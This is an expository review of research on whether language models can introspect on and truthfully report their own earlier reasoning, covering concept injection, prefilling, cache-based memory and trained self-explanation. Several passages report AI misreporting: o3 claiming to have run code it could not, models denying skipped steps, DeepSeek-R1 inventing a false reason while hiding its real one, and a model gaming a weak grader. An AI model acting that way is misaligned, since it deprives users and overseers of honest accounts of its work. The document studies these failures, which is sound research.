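When a transformer reprocesses its own answer, it recovers, apart from rounding, the vectors from which it produced that answer. Rereading is therefore much closer to remembering for a transformer than for a person, who recovers the words of an old letter by rereading it but not the state of mind in which they wrote it.

If a developer pastes a stranger's words into the model's turn, the model computes the same keys and values as if it had generated the words itself. The cache therefore doesn't record which words the model wrote, which limits its use as a memory. The model can only compare the pasted words with what it was about to write, which the vectors just before them partly encode.

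Once the software has deleted a reasoning trace, the model can't recompute the trace's keys and values. The answer's vectors also lose information, because the model now computes them without the trace in its context. In a related setting, Qasim and colleagues tested five methods that save memory by discarding parts of the cache. The resulting text matched the original on only 5% to 28% of tokens.

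### Criteria for introspection

Having the right vectors available does not mean that a model uses them when it describes itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions that a self-report must meet to count as introspective:

- Accuracy: the description must be true. Models often fail this condition, for example when they describe how they did a sum.
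- Grounding: the description must depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model may correctly call itself a transformer only because its training taught it to.
- Internality: the influence must not run through the model's own output. A model that notices from its strange replies that someone has jailbroken it is only reading the transcript.
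- Metacognitive representation: the model must register that it is in the state before it reports it. Suppose researchers stimulate a model until it is about to output "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. The answer "I am thinking about love" may be no more than that impulse finding a place in a sentence.

To genuinely recall its earlier reasoning, a model must describe an earlier state accurately, and the description must causally depend on that state (grounding). That causal link must also run inside the model and not through the text it has written (internality), which rules out the sceptics' explanation that the model infers a cause from the transcript. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments give only indirect evidence for the fourth condition, metacognitive representation, which requires the description to come from an internal representation of the state itself.

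### Injected concepts

Ordinary conversations can't test grounding well because the model's internal state follows from the text, so a report that fits the state could always come from the text instead. Lindsey separated the two with concept injection, which changes the activations without changing the text. To get a pattern for "bread", he recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words.

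He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so in half the trials. He asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A response counted as a success only if the model identified the concept and reported the injection before mentioning the word. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Opus 4.1 never reported an injection when there was none.

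An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The number of "yes" answers did not rise. He also considered that the model might report a detection only so that it could talk about the concept. When he invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

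Failures were far more common than successes. When Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. The successful reports probably contain inventions too. Lindsey could check that the model had detected the right concept, but he couldn't check its claims about how the thought felt. When he dropped the explanation of the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested introspection.

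This experiment provides little evidence about memory, because the injection continued while the model wrote its answer. In another experiment, Lindsey injected a concept only while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked which word it was thinking about. He separately asked it to copy out the sentence. All the models did both tasks well above chance, so information from an injection can survive into a later answer without overwriting the text.

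### Disowning a prefilled word

Lindsey's closest experiment to asking a model "why did you say that?" used prefilling, in which a developer writes the beginning of the model's response. Lindsey showed a model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated answer, such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Models typically said it was an accident.

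A model that disowned the prefilled word "bread" could have worked out afresh which word would suit the sentence, or it could have compared "bread" with what it had been about to write. To find out which, Lindsey injected the concept of bread while Opus 4.1 processed the sentence, before the prefilled word. The text did not change, but the model now disowned the word less often and tended to accept it as intended.

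Lindsey repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and with two controls. In one, he injected an unrelated concept to test whether any disturbance would have the same effect. In the other, he injected the right concept later, during the question about whether the word was an accident. This did not have a similar effect, which shows that the model's answer depended on its state before the word appeared. The effect was strongest slightly over halfway through the network, while the detection of injected thoughts worked best about two-thirds of the way through. He concludes that models have several narrow mechanisms rather than one general ability to introspect.

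With the injection, the model's answer was wrong, because Lindsey had still supplied the word. This error is useful evidence because the injection should not have changed the answer if it depended only on the text.

However, when Opus 4.1 accepted a prefilled word, it made up an explanation for why the word had come to mind, even though it had access to its earlier state. In one of Lindsey's two examples, it gave the explanation confidently. In the other, it noticed that the explanation was bizarre and backed away from it. The split-brain patient who explained the shovel by the chicken shed made up a reason in much the same way.

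The whole effect could also come from ordinary text prediction. Any program that predicts text has to detect words that don't fit, and people online often apologise for typos or for replying to the wrong comment. A model could learn from this that apologies follow odd words, and the injection may only have made "bread" seem less odd. Lindsey proposes a similar mechanism, a circuit that checks a token against the model's earlier predictions. Even on this account, the model's answer is grounded, because it depends on a stored prediction, but the experiment can't establish that the model recognises that prediction as its own intention.

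### Injection in the first turn only

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, isolated memory more cleanly by removing the injection before asking about it. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model with 64 layers. They injected a concept into layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a first exchange. They then stopped the injection, added a question about it and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes". The text of the first exchange was the same in every trial, so only the cache could carry information about the injection.

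With the question alone, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how the cache makes earlier states available. These additions raised the probability to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. These are probabilities of a single word, so they aren't directly comparable with the 20% of written answers that succeeded in Lindsey's test.

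Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also used the logit lens, a method that converts the vectors at each intermediate layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. The signal for "yes" appeared around layer 48. It was strongest between layers 58 and 62, where the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100%, and then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. A model can therefore hold information about an earlier state and still answer "no" when asked about it.

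Pearson-Vogel and colleagues do not know what causes this drop. Training on human feedback may discourage claims about inner states, the pretraining text may contain few such claims by AI systems, or the model may default to "no" when a question is unfamiliar. They summarise a study by Macar and colleagues (2026) that supports the first explanation. Macar's group removed directions associated with refusal from the activations of Gemma 3 27B, and detection of injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The group traced detection to a circuit in which "no" is the default and evidence of an injection suppresses it, much as recognising a name suppresses "can't answer" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Base models lacked the ability to detect injections, so post-training seems both to create the ability and to limit how often it shows in the output.

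The document had the opposite effect in Llama 3.3 70B, where accuracy fell from 75.2% without it to 37.9% with it. Accuracy here is the average of the success rates on trials with and without an injection, so 50% is chance. Even in Qwen-32B, other prompts did better. Asking whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", without describing an injection, gave up to 84% accuracy, and worked best alongside meaningless filler text. Telling the model, falsely, that the researchers had fine-tuned its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth. The document therefore seems unlikely to have taught the model how to introspect, and may just have made it more willing to answer "yes".

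Some of the shift may also reflect general uncertainty. Injections barely changed the answers to plain factual questions, but they shifted answers about commonly misunderstood facts, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. The largest shift for questions about injections was 39.1 points, but in several conditions the answers about misunderstood facts shifted more than the answers about injections.

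A second task provides better evidence that the cache held specific content. The model saw a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and had to pick the injected one. With the best prompt, its choices, read out at layer 62, carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. It identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread".

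### Detecting that something happened

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models detect that something unusual has happened without identifying it. They repeated Lindsey's detection experiment with 821 concepts on two much larger open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among coherent answers, Qwen reported an injection up to 53.9% of the time, depending on the layer, but named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time. Llama's highest rates were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection in control trials.

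Of the 4,733 wrong concepts that Qwen named, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The models' wrong guesses were common, concrete and pleasant words, whereas partial access to the content should have produced guesses that resembled the injected concept. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words, and correct ones after about 15 to 43, depending on the layer. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model first detects a disturbance and names the right concept only if the continuing injection pushes it to do so.

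They tested this by stopping the injection at the end of the user's question, before the model began its answer. Detection stayed almost the same, but the model mentioned the injected concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers. In another test, they put the concept's name into the model's earlier reply. This helped the model identify the concept far more than it helped the model detect an injection.

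Lederman and Mahowald compare their results to Nisbett and Wilson's view of human introspection, with real detection followed by an invented account of the content. They also object that the result from Qwen-32B's list of nine concepts shows only that an injection leaves traces in the cache. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. In their data, identification was best under a prompt where detection was no better than chance.

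The detection results also have weaknesses. At many layers, Qwen reported an injection just as often when asked about another model as when asked about itself. Even at a layer and strength that Lederman and Mahowald considered informative, 29% of the time it claimed to feel as if it had hands. It reported injections in itself more often than that, so they still consider the effect genuine there. For Llama, they kept only injection strengths at which detection peaked at 25% or more, which favours a positive result. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a failed attempt to replicate Lindsey's findings with the same model and tentatively attributes those findings to Anthropic's post-training.

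### Disturbed text and disturbed activations

A model can notice something unusual without knowing whether the disturbance was in its activations or in the text. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this by adding trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, for example by telling the model it was obsessed with that concept, without directly changing the activations.

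When the models could report only an injected thought or nothing unusual, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B detected real injections and rarely raised false alarms in ordinary trials. But they also labelled prompts whose text had been manipulated as injections. Singh and colleagues then added manipulated text as a third possible answer. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Gemma mostly reported that nothing had happened. Qwen2.5-72B hardly reacted in either version of the test.

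Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only be detecting anomalies. This seriously weakens the idea that a model monitors its own thoughts, but is less of a problem for the idea that its reports depend on earlier states. Injection and control trials use the same text, so a different answer must come from the activations, even though the models evidently can't tell how the disturbance got there. Singh and colleagues had no access to Claude's activations, so they couldn't run their test on the models that had performed best in Lindsey's tests.

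### Privileged access

Singh and colleagues distinguish privileged access from introspection in a stronger sense. A model has privileged access if it can report something about its internal states that nobody could work out from the input alone. They accept that Lindsey's original design meets this condition, but don't consider that enough for introspection. A model that classifies a film review as positive also bases its answer on its internal states, and nobody calls that introspection. They would require evidence that a separate process takes the model's own computation as its subject, and behaviour alone can't provide that evidence.

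Other apparent successes do not meet even the weaker condition. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) measured a model's activations on various sentences, sorted the sentences into two groups by the result, and showed the model labelled examples. The model then predicted the labels of new sentences with some success. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier did about as well using only the vectors that enter the first layer, before the network has processed them. When they removed the link between the labels and the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always choosing the more common label.

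The results on self-prediction are mixed. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own responses to hypothetical prompts, such as the second letter of the word they would output. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a different model trained on records of that behaviour. They took this as a sign of privileged access. Singh and colleagues point out that the models were trained for the task and may have run the hypothetical prompt internally and used the result to answer. That would be useful self-knowledge, but it wouldn't require memory of an earlier state.

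Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) reported a negative result in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. According to Lindsey's summary, they found that a model predicts another model's output better the more alike the two are, and that a model's advantage in predicting itself was no larger than expected from this similarity. Lindsey agrees that such studies don't show awareness of internal processing, though he thinks models benefit from access to their own learned concepts. Mahowald also co-authored the study that found content-agnostic detection, so the two results are better seen as answers to different questions than as a dispute between believers and sceptics. Song's group tested knowledge of language, and the later study tested whether models notice a disturbance.

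### Where the information sits

If later tokens can only look up results at the layer where the model stored them, moving a result to an earlier layer should make it easier to report. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) found evidence for a related effect. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, each with hidden preferences about five attributes of a product. One character might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and little about its price. The training data contained only choices, and the researchers asked the model about the preferences in separate conversations.

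The model learned to make the intended choices before it could accurately describe how it made them. Early in training, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences but only 0.25 with its own description of those preferences. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had never been trained to describe its preferences.

Atkinson and colleagues then switched off parts of the training's effect, layer by layer. The later version of the model relied on layers about five or six lower than the earlier version did. A smaller, 40-layer model couldn't describe its preferences when they trained all its layers, but its descriptions became markedly more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. The researchers suggest that a model can describe a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for the layers that produce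 descriptions to use it.

They also compared 32 pairs of models and found that, in those with accurate descriptions, the choices and descriptions depended on more of the same components. This supports grounding, because the two then share a cause. However, the preferences were lasting results of training, and the models were not recalling how they had made a particular choice. The experiment still bears on the sceptics' argument about depth, because it suggests that training can move information to where a model can report it, even if the architecture stays the same.

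### From single concepts to a chain of reasons

These experiments show that models have limited and unreliable access to their earlier states. A later answer can depend on a stored level of confidence, on whether a word matched an earlier prediction, or on a trace of an injected concept. None of the experiments shows a model recalling the sequence of steps that led to an answer. Lindsey leaves open whether his method would work for even a single complete statement, and a reason usually consists of several statements and the links between them.

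Testing whether a model recalls its reasoning would require a question with an intermediate step that the model doesn't write down. Researchers could replace that step in the activations while the model answers, remove the change, and then ask how it reached the answer. The replacement would have to lead to the same answer as the original step, so that the transcript didn't reveal the change. A model that recalled its reasoning would name the replacement, while one that only reread the conversation would name the step people normally take.

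## Whether models report the reasoning they used

A false explanation of an earlier answer can have different causes, depending on what the model could read when the user asked for it. If the reasoning took place only in the activations, an accurate report requires access to earlier internal states, and models have only limited, unreliable access to them. If the model wrote its reasoning down and the software then deleted it, much of the record is gone. If the written reasoning is still in the conversation, the model can read it, so a false explanation suggests a problem with training rather than missing information.

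### Reasoning that was never written down

In a study published in Anthropic's online research series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Two groups of features work in parallel. One estimates the size of the sum, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get something near 92. The other computes the exact last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. The model then outputs 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

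When asked how it got the answer, Haiku replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method schools teach. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same parallel features as before. The explanation is partly right, because the model does combine the 6 and the 9, but the carrying appears to be invented.

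The feature for the last digit is also active in contexts that don't look like arithmetic, such as when Haiku completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Each volume's year of publication is 1959 plus the volume number. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does part of the sum.

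Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. Its method for adding came from training that adjusted the weights until the sums came out right, and nothing required that method to match the explanations.

Haiku's explanations can also be correct. In another test, the model read about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and had to name one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances and gave preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, as the reason. The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, but features for it were active before Haiku answered. When the researchers suppressed them, Haiku suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem.

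The stated reason was therefore a real cause of the answer. But Haiku could have given it without any access to its own processing, because a medical textbook would give the same reason. In the addition example, Haiku described the textbook method instead of the one it had used, as Nisbett and Wilson's account of people would predict.

The addition example doesn't prove that Haiku had no access to its method. The researchers mapped the features that produced 95, but not the ones that produced the explanation, so Haiku may have had access to some intermediate results without using them in its explanation. Lindsey also points out that a model that confabulates in such cases may still genuinely introspect at other times.

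### Invented actions and discarded reasoning

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce published tests of a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The model had no tool for running code in these conversations, but it often claimed to have done so, in one case on its own laptop. When users questioned its results, it invented more details to defend them, much as Moscovitch's patient HW explained his four children by saying they were adopted.

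Transluce suggested several causes. Some could affect any chatbot, such as ordinary hallucination, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, or training with graders who could not check what the model had done. OpenAI also built o3 to use Python during its reasoning, so with the tool switched off, the model may have kept describing what it usually does. Two other causes apply particularly to reasoning models. Rewards for correct final answers may encourage guessing, and o3 has to answer questions about reasoning it can no longer access.

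If the system had dropped o3's reasoning after each turn, as OpenAI's documentation describes, the truthful answer would have been that o3 couldn't tell how it had found a number. If graders preferred a plausible account, training would have taught the model to give one.

People also confabulate when they lack a good record of a decision. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photos before asking for reasons, and many participants explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. A 2021 study by Rebouillat and colleagues found that misleading feedback influenced such reports more when the participant's internal evidence was weak. A model whose reasoning trace is gone is probably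 in a comparable position, because it has little evidence besides its answer.

But discarded reasoning can't be the whole explanation. It doesn't explain false claims made in the same turn as the reasoning, because the trace is still in context then. It also doesn't explain the laptop claim, because a model with no record of its work could still conclude that it does not own a computer.

Some commentators on an online forum regard many of o3's claims as improvisation. One user reported that o3 claimed to have spent a weekend or an afternoon reading documents, when the task had taken 36 seconds. Nobody would believe this, and the claim served no apparent purpose, but a person given the same task might truthfully say it. On this view, the model fills in details that would be normal for a human author, as it learned to do in pretraining. Others reply that o3's behaviour is what one would expect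 from reinforcement learning graded by another language model, which may reward claims of thorough work that it cannot check.

Halstead and Westover describe how training could teach a model to lie about its reasoning. They gave o3-mini a program that finds the prime factors of 6,340,427, told it to carry out every step, and asked it to say afterwards whether it had skipped any. The number is 1,861 × 3,407, but the model nearly always found no factors and called it prime. In their clearest example, the model acknowledged skipping steps in its summarised reasoning, then denied it in its answer.

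One proposed cause of models misreporting their reasoning is deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains models to reason about written guidelines. In its reinforcement learning stage, the grader sees the answer but not the reasoning trace. A model that has taken a shortcut can therefore get a higher reward by denying it than by admitting it, as long as the result looks right.

To test this, Halstead and Westover compared o1 with o1-preview, which they say OpenAI trained without that stage. In their table, which covers five versions of the prompt, o1 lied in 123 of 150 runs and o1-preview in 61 of about 150, or roughly 82% and 40%. Their text, however, gives 27% and 6.7%. The two models may also differ in other parts of their training. If the explanation is right, a model should lie more when a comment in the code suggests that the number is prime, because it should then be more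 confident in its shortcut. The researchers saw this in o3-mini, but in their table the other two models lied slightly more often without the comment.

This is weak evidence about the cause. The o3-mini example is more useful for showing that a model can misreport reasoning it has just written, when missing information can't explain the error. For o3, developers could test which explanation is right by restoring the deleted trace and repeating the follow-up questions. If the inventions then became rare, the missing record would be the likely cause, but if they stayed as common, the likely cause would be training.

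### Reasoning left in the trace

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted a reason in the traces of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then asked each model to explain its answer. They used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that models almost always included, such as Einstein in the list of scientists.

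The researchers inserted a hint into the model's reasoning trace, a sentence telling it to leave out the expected item, and the model continued from there. Plausible hints gave a respectable reason, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name, while extreme hints gave hatred of humans as the reason. The models included the expected item in more than 99% of answers without a hint but usually left it out with one, so the hint clearly affected the answer.

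Hao and colleagues then asked why the item was missing and collected 30,000 follow-up answers. They counted an answer as disclosure only if it gave the planted reason and presented it as the model's own.

| Model | Item still listed, extreme hint | Hint disclosed, extreme | Item still listed, plausible hint | Hint disclosed, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
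| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

These figures are evidence of a behavioural cause only if the trace was still in context when the models answered the follow-up question. Hao and colleagues never say outright that it was, but their results leave little doubt. Both full conversations they print include the earlier trace, and in one of them DeepSeek-R1 recalls the planted motive. Each of the three models also disclosed the extreme hint in at least 24 of 100 runs on at least one question. Nobody could work out from a list of scientists that its author had omitted Einstein out of hatred for humans, so the models must have read it in the trace.

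Qwen3-235B disclosed plausible hints about four times as often as extreme ones, although both were in the same place. This is the clearest evidence that lack of access did not explain the omissions. The model could report what the trace contained, but whether it did depended on how bad the reason sounded.

The exact rates are less certain because the paper describes its method inconsistently. One part describes asking the follow-up question only when the model had left the item out, and another describes asking it in all 30,000 cases. If it was asked every time, models sometimes had to explain an omission that never happened. If none of those answers counted as disclosure, DeepSeek-R1's rate for plausible hints among real omissions would be 35.3/56.4, or about 63%, rather than 35%. Its rate for extreme hints would rise only from 5% to 7%. Disclosure of extreme hints is therefore low under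 either description.

The printed conversations also begin with an instruction that the reasoning section is private and that the user can't see it without the model's permission. A model might reasonably take this as grounds for not mentioning the hint. Safety training may also discourage models from writing that they hate humans, whatever the question. Either would explain a refusal to answer but wouldn't justify making up a different reason.

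In one conversation, DeepSeek-R1 knowingly gave a false reason, as far as its trace can be trusted. In the trace, it recalled excluding Einstein out of resentment, noted that it could not reveal this, and planned a more academic justification. It then answered that Einstein's main work came too early in the century. This is closer to a lie than to a confabulation, because the model had the real reason available and gave another. In the other conversation, the model's trace described the omission as deliberately provocative and included a search for respectable arguments, but did not mention hatred. That could be concealment or a confabulated explanation. The disclosure rates do not distinguish between the two, and they also count vague replies as non-disclosure.

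The position of the hint also affected whether the model disclosed it. In a case study with a list of American presidents, DeepSeek-R1 left out Lincoln regardless of where the hint appeared. When the hint was in the user's message, the model explained that the user had asked for the omission. When it was in the system prompt or the trace, the model invented historical criteria to justify the omission.

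To find out why Qwen3-8B withheld the hint, Hao and colleagues examined its activations while it wrote its explanations. The activations correlated more strongly with a direction for sycophancy (up to 0.56) than with one for dishonesty (up to 0.41). Both figures are maxima across the 50 questions, and the analysis includes no comparison with truthful explanations, so it reveals little about the cause.

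Even an accurate reading of a model's reasoning trace can miss what caused its answer, because Anthropic found that reasoning models often used hints in a question without mentioning them in their traces. Anthropic tried training Claude to rely more on its trace for difficult mathematics and coding problems, hoping it would mention hints more often. This helped at first, but the improvement levelled off. Developers could instead reward or penalise a model for the contents of its trace, but that can teach it to hide things there.

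### Answers fixed before the trace

One reason for such omissions is that a model may settle on its answer before it writes any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They asked the models to think step by step and answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

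The researchers recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning began. They averaged them separately for questions that the model went on to answer with "yes" and with "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

For each new question, they measured how closely the activations pointed in the direction w and used this to predict the final answer. On questions about anachronisms and about acceptable social behaviour, the AUROC was about 0.99 or higher for every model. It was 0.81 to 0.96 on sports questions and 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction.

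Logical deduction was also the task where written reasoning helped most. It raised the accuracy of the largest model, Gemma 2 9B, from 65% to 90%, but made almost no difference on anachronisms. This suggests that the model works out some answers in the trace, and that it often has an answer before it starts writing when it doesn't need the trace.

An answer might be predictable before the model has chosen it, because an easy question can have features that lead to the same answer every time. Cox and colleagues therefore replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of answers changed. They also steered the models along w at each new token. This often reversed the answer, and did so more often than adding a random vector of the same length at right angles to w. One model had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi to be implausible.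 After steering, it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. In other cases, the model stated true facts and then drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

The Messi example looks like a secondary confabulation, an invented fact that makes an existing answer seem reasonable. But because the steering continued throughout the reasoning, it may have changed the reasoning directly instead of changing an earlier decision. The ellipsis test is better evidence that the answer came first, although it used only 50 questions per combination, and the model had originally answered all of them correctly.

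These results are compatible with the effect of planted hints. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning on anachronisms with a misleading version, every model changed more than half of its answers. A model can have an answer ready and still abandon it when the reasoning supports a different one. The findings may apply less to models trained specifically to reason. Cox and colleagues steered only one such model, and its answers rarely changed, whether they used w or a random direction.

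If an answer came before the trace, a model that later summarises the trace accurately is reporting honestly on a misleading record.

### Training models to describe their own choices

Since ordinary training rarely rewards accurate self-explanation, several groups have tried rewarding it directly. This requires knowing the right explanation in advance.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, got around this by creating the preferences themselves, a design that Atkinson and colleagues later adapted for Qwen3-32B. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on nothing but choices, 50 for each of 100 fictional characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each character gave five attributes random weights between −100 and 100 and chose the option with the higher total:

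score = Σᵢ ωᵢaᵢ

Here ωᵢ is the weight of attribute i, such as ceiling height, and aᵢ is its normalised value for that option.

The researchers used new choices by the trained models to estimate the weights the models used, and asked the models to report those weights. The correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Reports from the original models, which lacked the new preferences, had correlations of 0.10 and −0.01 with the same estimates. The trained models therefore weren't relying on common sense about what people like in a flat.

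Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also made the models' reports of preferences the researchers had not instilled more accurate. For 100 new characters and types of choice, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. In a recent study, people reached about 0.80 on a comparable task.

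The transfer to existing preferences is promising, but common sense is harder to rule out as an explanation there. A model can guess that someone buying cereal cares about taste, and the training may have taught it to turn such guesses into more accurate numbers. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models introspect at all, because learning a preference might separately teach a model to describe itself as having it. They tested only choices between options with several attributes. As in the study by Atkinson and colleagues, even perfect reports would not involve recalling earlier reasoning.

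Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, took the right explanations from interpretability experiments. They trained models to answer three types of question about a target model:

- Which inputs activate a given internal feature?
- How would the output change if researchers replaced a particular activation?
- How would the answer change without part of the prompt, such as a hint?

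The question of whether a hint changed the model's answer is close to what users want to know. If removing "Hint: B" changes the answer, the hint was a cause, whatever reasons the model gave. Researchers can check this by running the model with and without the hint, so nobody has to judge whether an explanation sounds convincing.

A copy of Llama 3.1 8B trained to describe the original model's features scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with reference descriptions of new features. Looking up the most similar feature in the training set scored 59, and an untrained copy scored 40, even when the researchers kept the best of its five attempts. The trained copy needed only 0.8% of the training data to match the look-up method.

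Li and colleagues also tested whether a model explains itself better than other models explain it. On the reference descriptions, Qwen3-8B scored 70 and the larger Llama 3.1 70B scored up to 74, not far behind Llama 3.1 8B explaining itself. The gap was much wider for complete activation vectors, which the training had not covered. For these, the score measured how well a description predicted the vector's activity on other text. Llama 3.1 8B scored 50, Llama 3.1 70B up to 34 and Qwen3-8B 21.

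However, the older Llama 3 8B scored 49, about as well as the target's own copy. The advantage seems to come from similar internal representations rather than from being the same model. The set-up also differs from ordinary self-explanation in two ways. Li and colleagues left the target model unchanged and trained a separate copy to explain it. For questions about features, they also inserted the relevant vector directly into the explaining model's input, so it had to interpret a state but not find or remember it.

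*Introspective Interpretability* (Li, dated 2024 but discussing work from late 2025) describes possible problems with training a model to explain itself directly. The training may change the model's behaviour, so that explanations that were correct at the start become false. Many training questions can also be answered correctly without access to the model's processing. For example, anyone can guess that "Paris" matters more than "the" when a model completes "Paris is the capital of". Li suggests that training could also make behaviour fit the explanation, so that a model that claims to ignore a user's suggested diagnosis would learn to ignore it.

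### Confessions

Another approach, described in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), is to train a model to report only whether it broke an instruction or took an unintended shortcut. After its main answer, the model writes a confession, which a grader rewards solely for honesty. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers trained GPT-5 on ordinary tasks and added the confession step 25% of the time. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes the resulting model as one that reveals any violations in its most recent response when asked.

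The method is meant to counter the incentive Halstead and Westover describe, in which a model loses reward by admitting a shortcut. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's Boaz Barak and colleagues compare a confession to an anonymous tip line where the model can report itself. Unlike a real offender, the model is rewarded for the report and keeps whatever it earned by misbehaving.

eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* gives the main results. Averaged over tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the probability that the model misbehaved and then failed to confess was about 4.4%. In some tests of hacking, it confessed to nearly 90% of violations.

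The 4.4% is a share of all runs, including those in which the model behaved well, so it does not show how often the model hides a violation. If the model misbehaves in half of all runs, 4.4% means that it hides about 9% of its violations. If it misbehaves in a tenth of runs, it hides 44% of them. The share of violations that the model confesses to is therefore the more useful measure.

Confession training also needs a grader that can recognise a false confession. To test this weakness, the researchers had a less capable model grade both the answers and the confessions. The stronger model learned to exploit flaws in the grading as training progressed. Barak and colleagues argue that a model is less likely to game a reward for honesty alone than the reward for a task. This is plausible when lying brings no advantage, but if the grader can't detect a violation, a false denial may earn as much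 reward as a true confession.

Confessions work better for invented actions than for invented reasons. A coding agent that falsely claims to have run its tests can check the log and admit that it didn't. Haiku could not have confessed to making up its explanation of how it added numbers unless it had some indication that the explanation was wrong.

### Identifying a state and explaining what it does

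Even an accurate report may not explain anything. Šekrst and Geld make this point about natural language autoencoders, an Anthropic method for turning activations into text. One copy of a model describes an activation vector h in English, and another copy turns the description back into a vector ĥ. Training rewards descriptions that make the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² small. These descriptions raise the same problem, although they aren't a model's answers to questions about itself.

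Šekrst and Geld imagine a description that reads, in effect, "this state responds to words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news". The part about "sorry" may be enough to reconstruct the vector, in which case the part about softening bad news could be false without lowering the score. The training therefore checks whether a description identifies the state, but not whether it describes the state's role correctly.

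The method's developers found that removing a true claim about the input text from a description made the reconstruction worse than removing a false one did. But false claims related to the text also helped more than unrelated ones, which suggests that the score rewards closeness rather than accuracy. The developers did not run this test on claims about the model's processing. Further training did not reduce the number of invented details.

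Researchers can test an explanation by changing the model's internal state and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. When Haiku is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Texas become active before it answers "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues replaced these with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". "The state that contains Dallas" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first indicates how the model got from the question to the answer.

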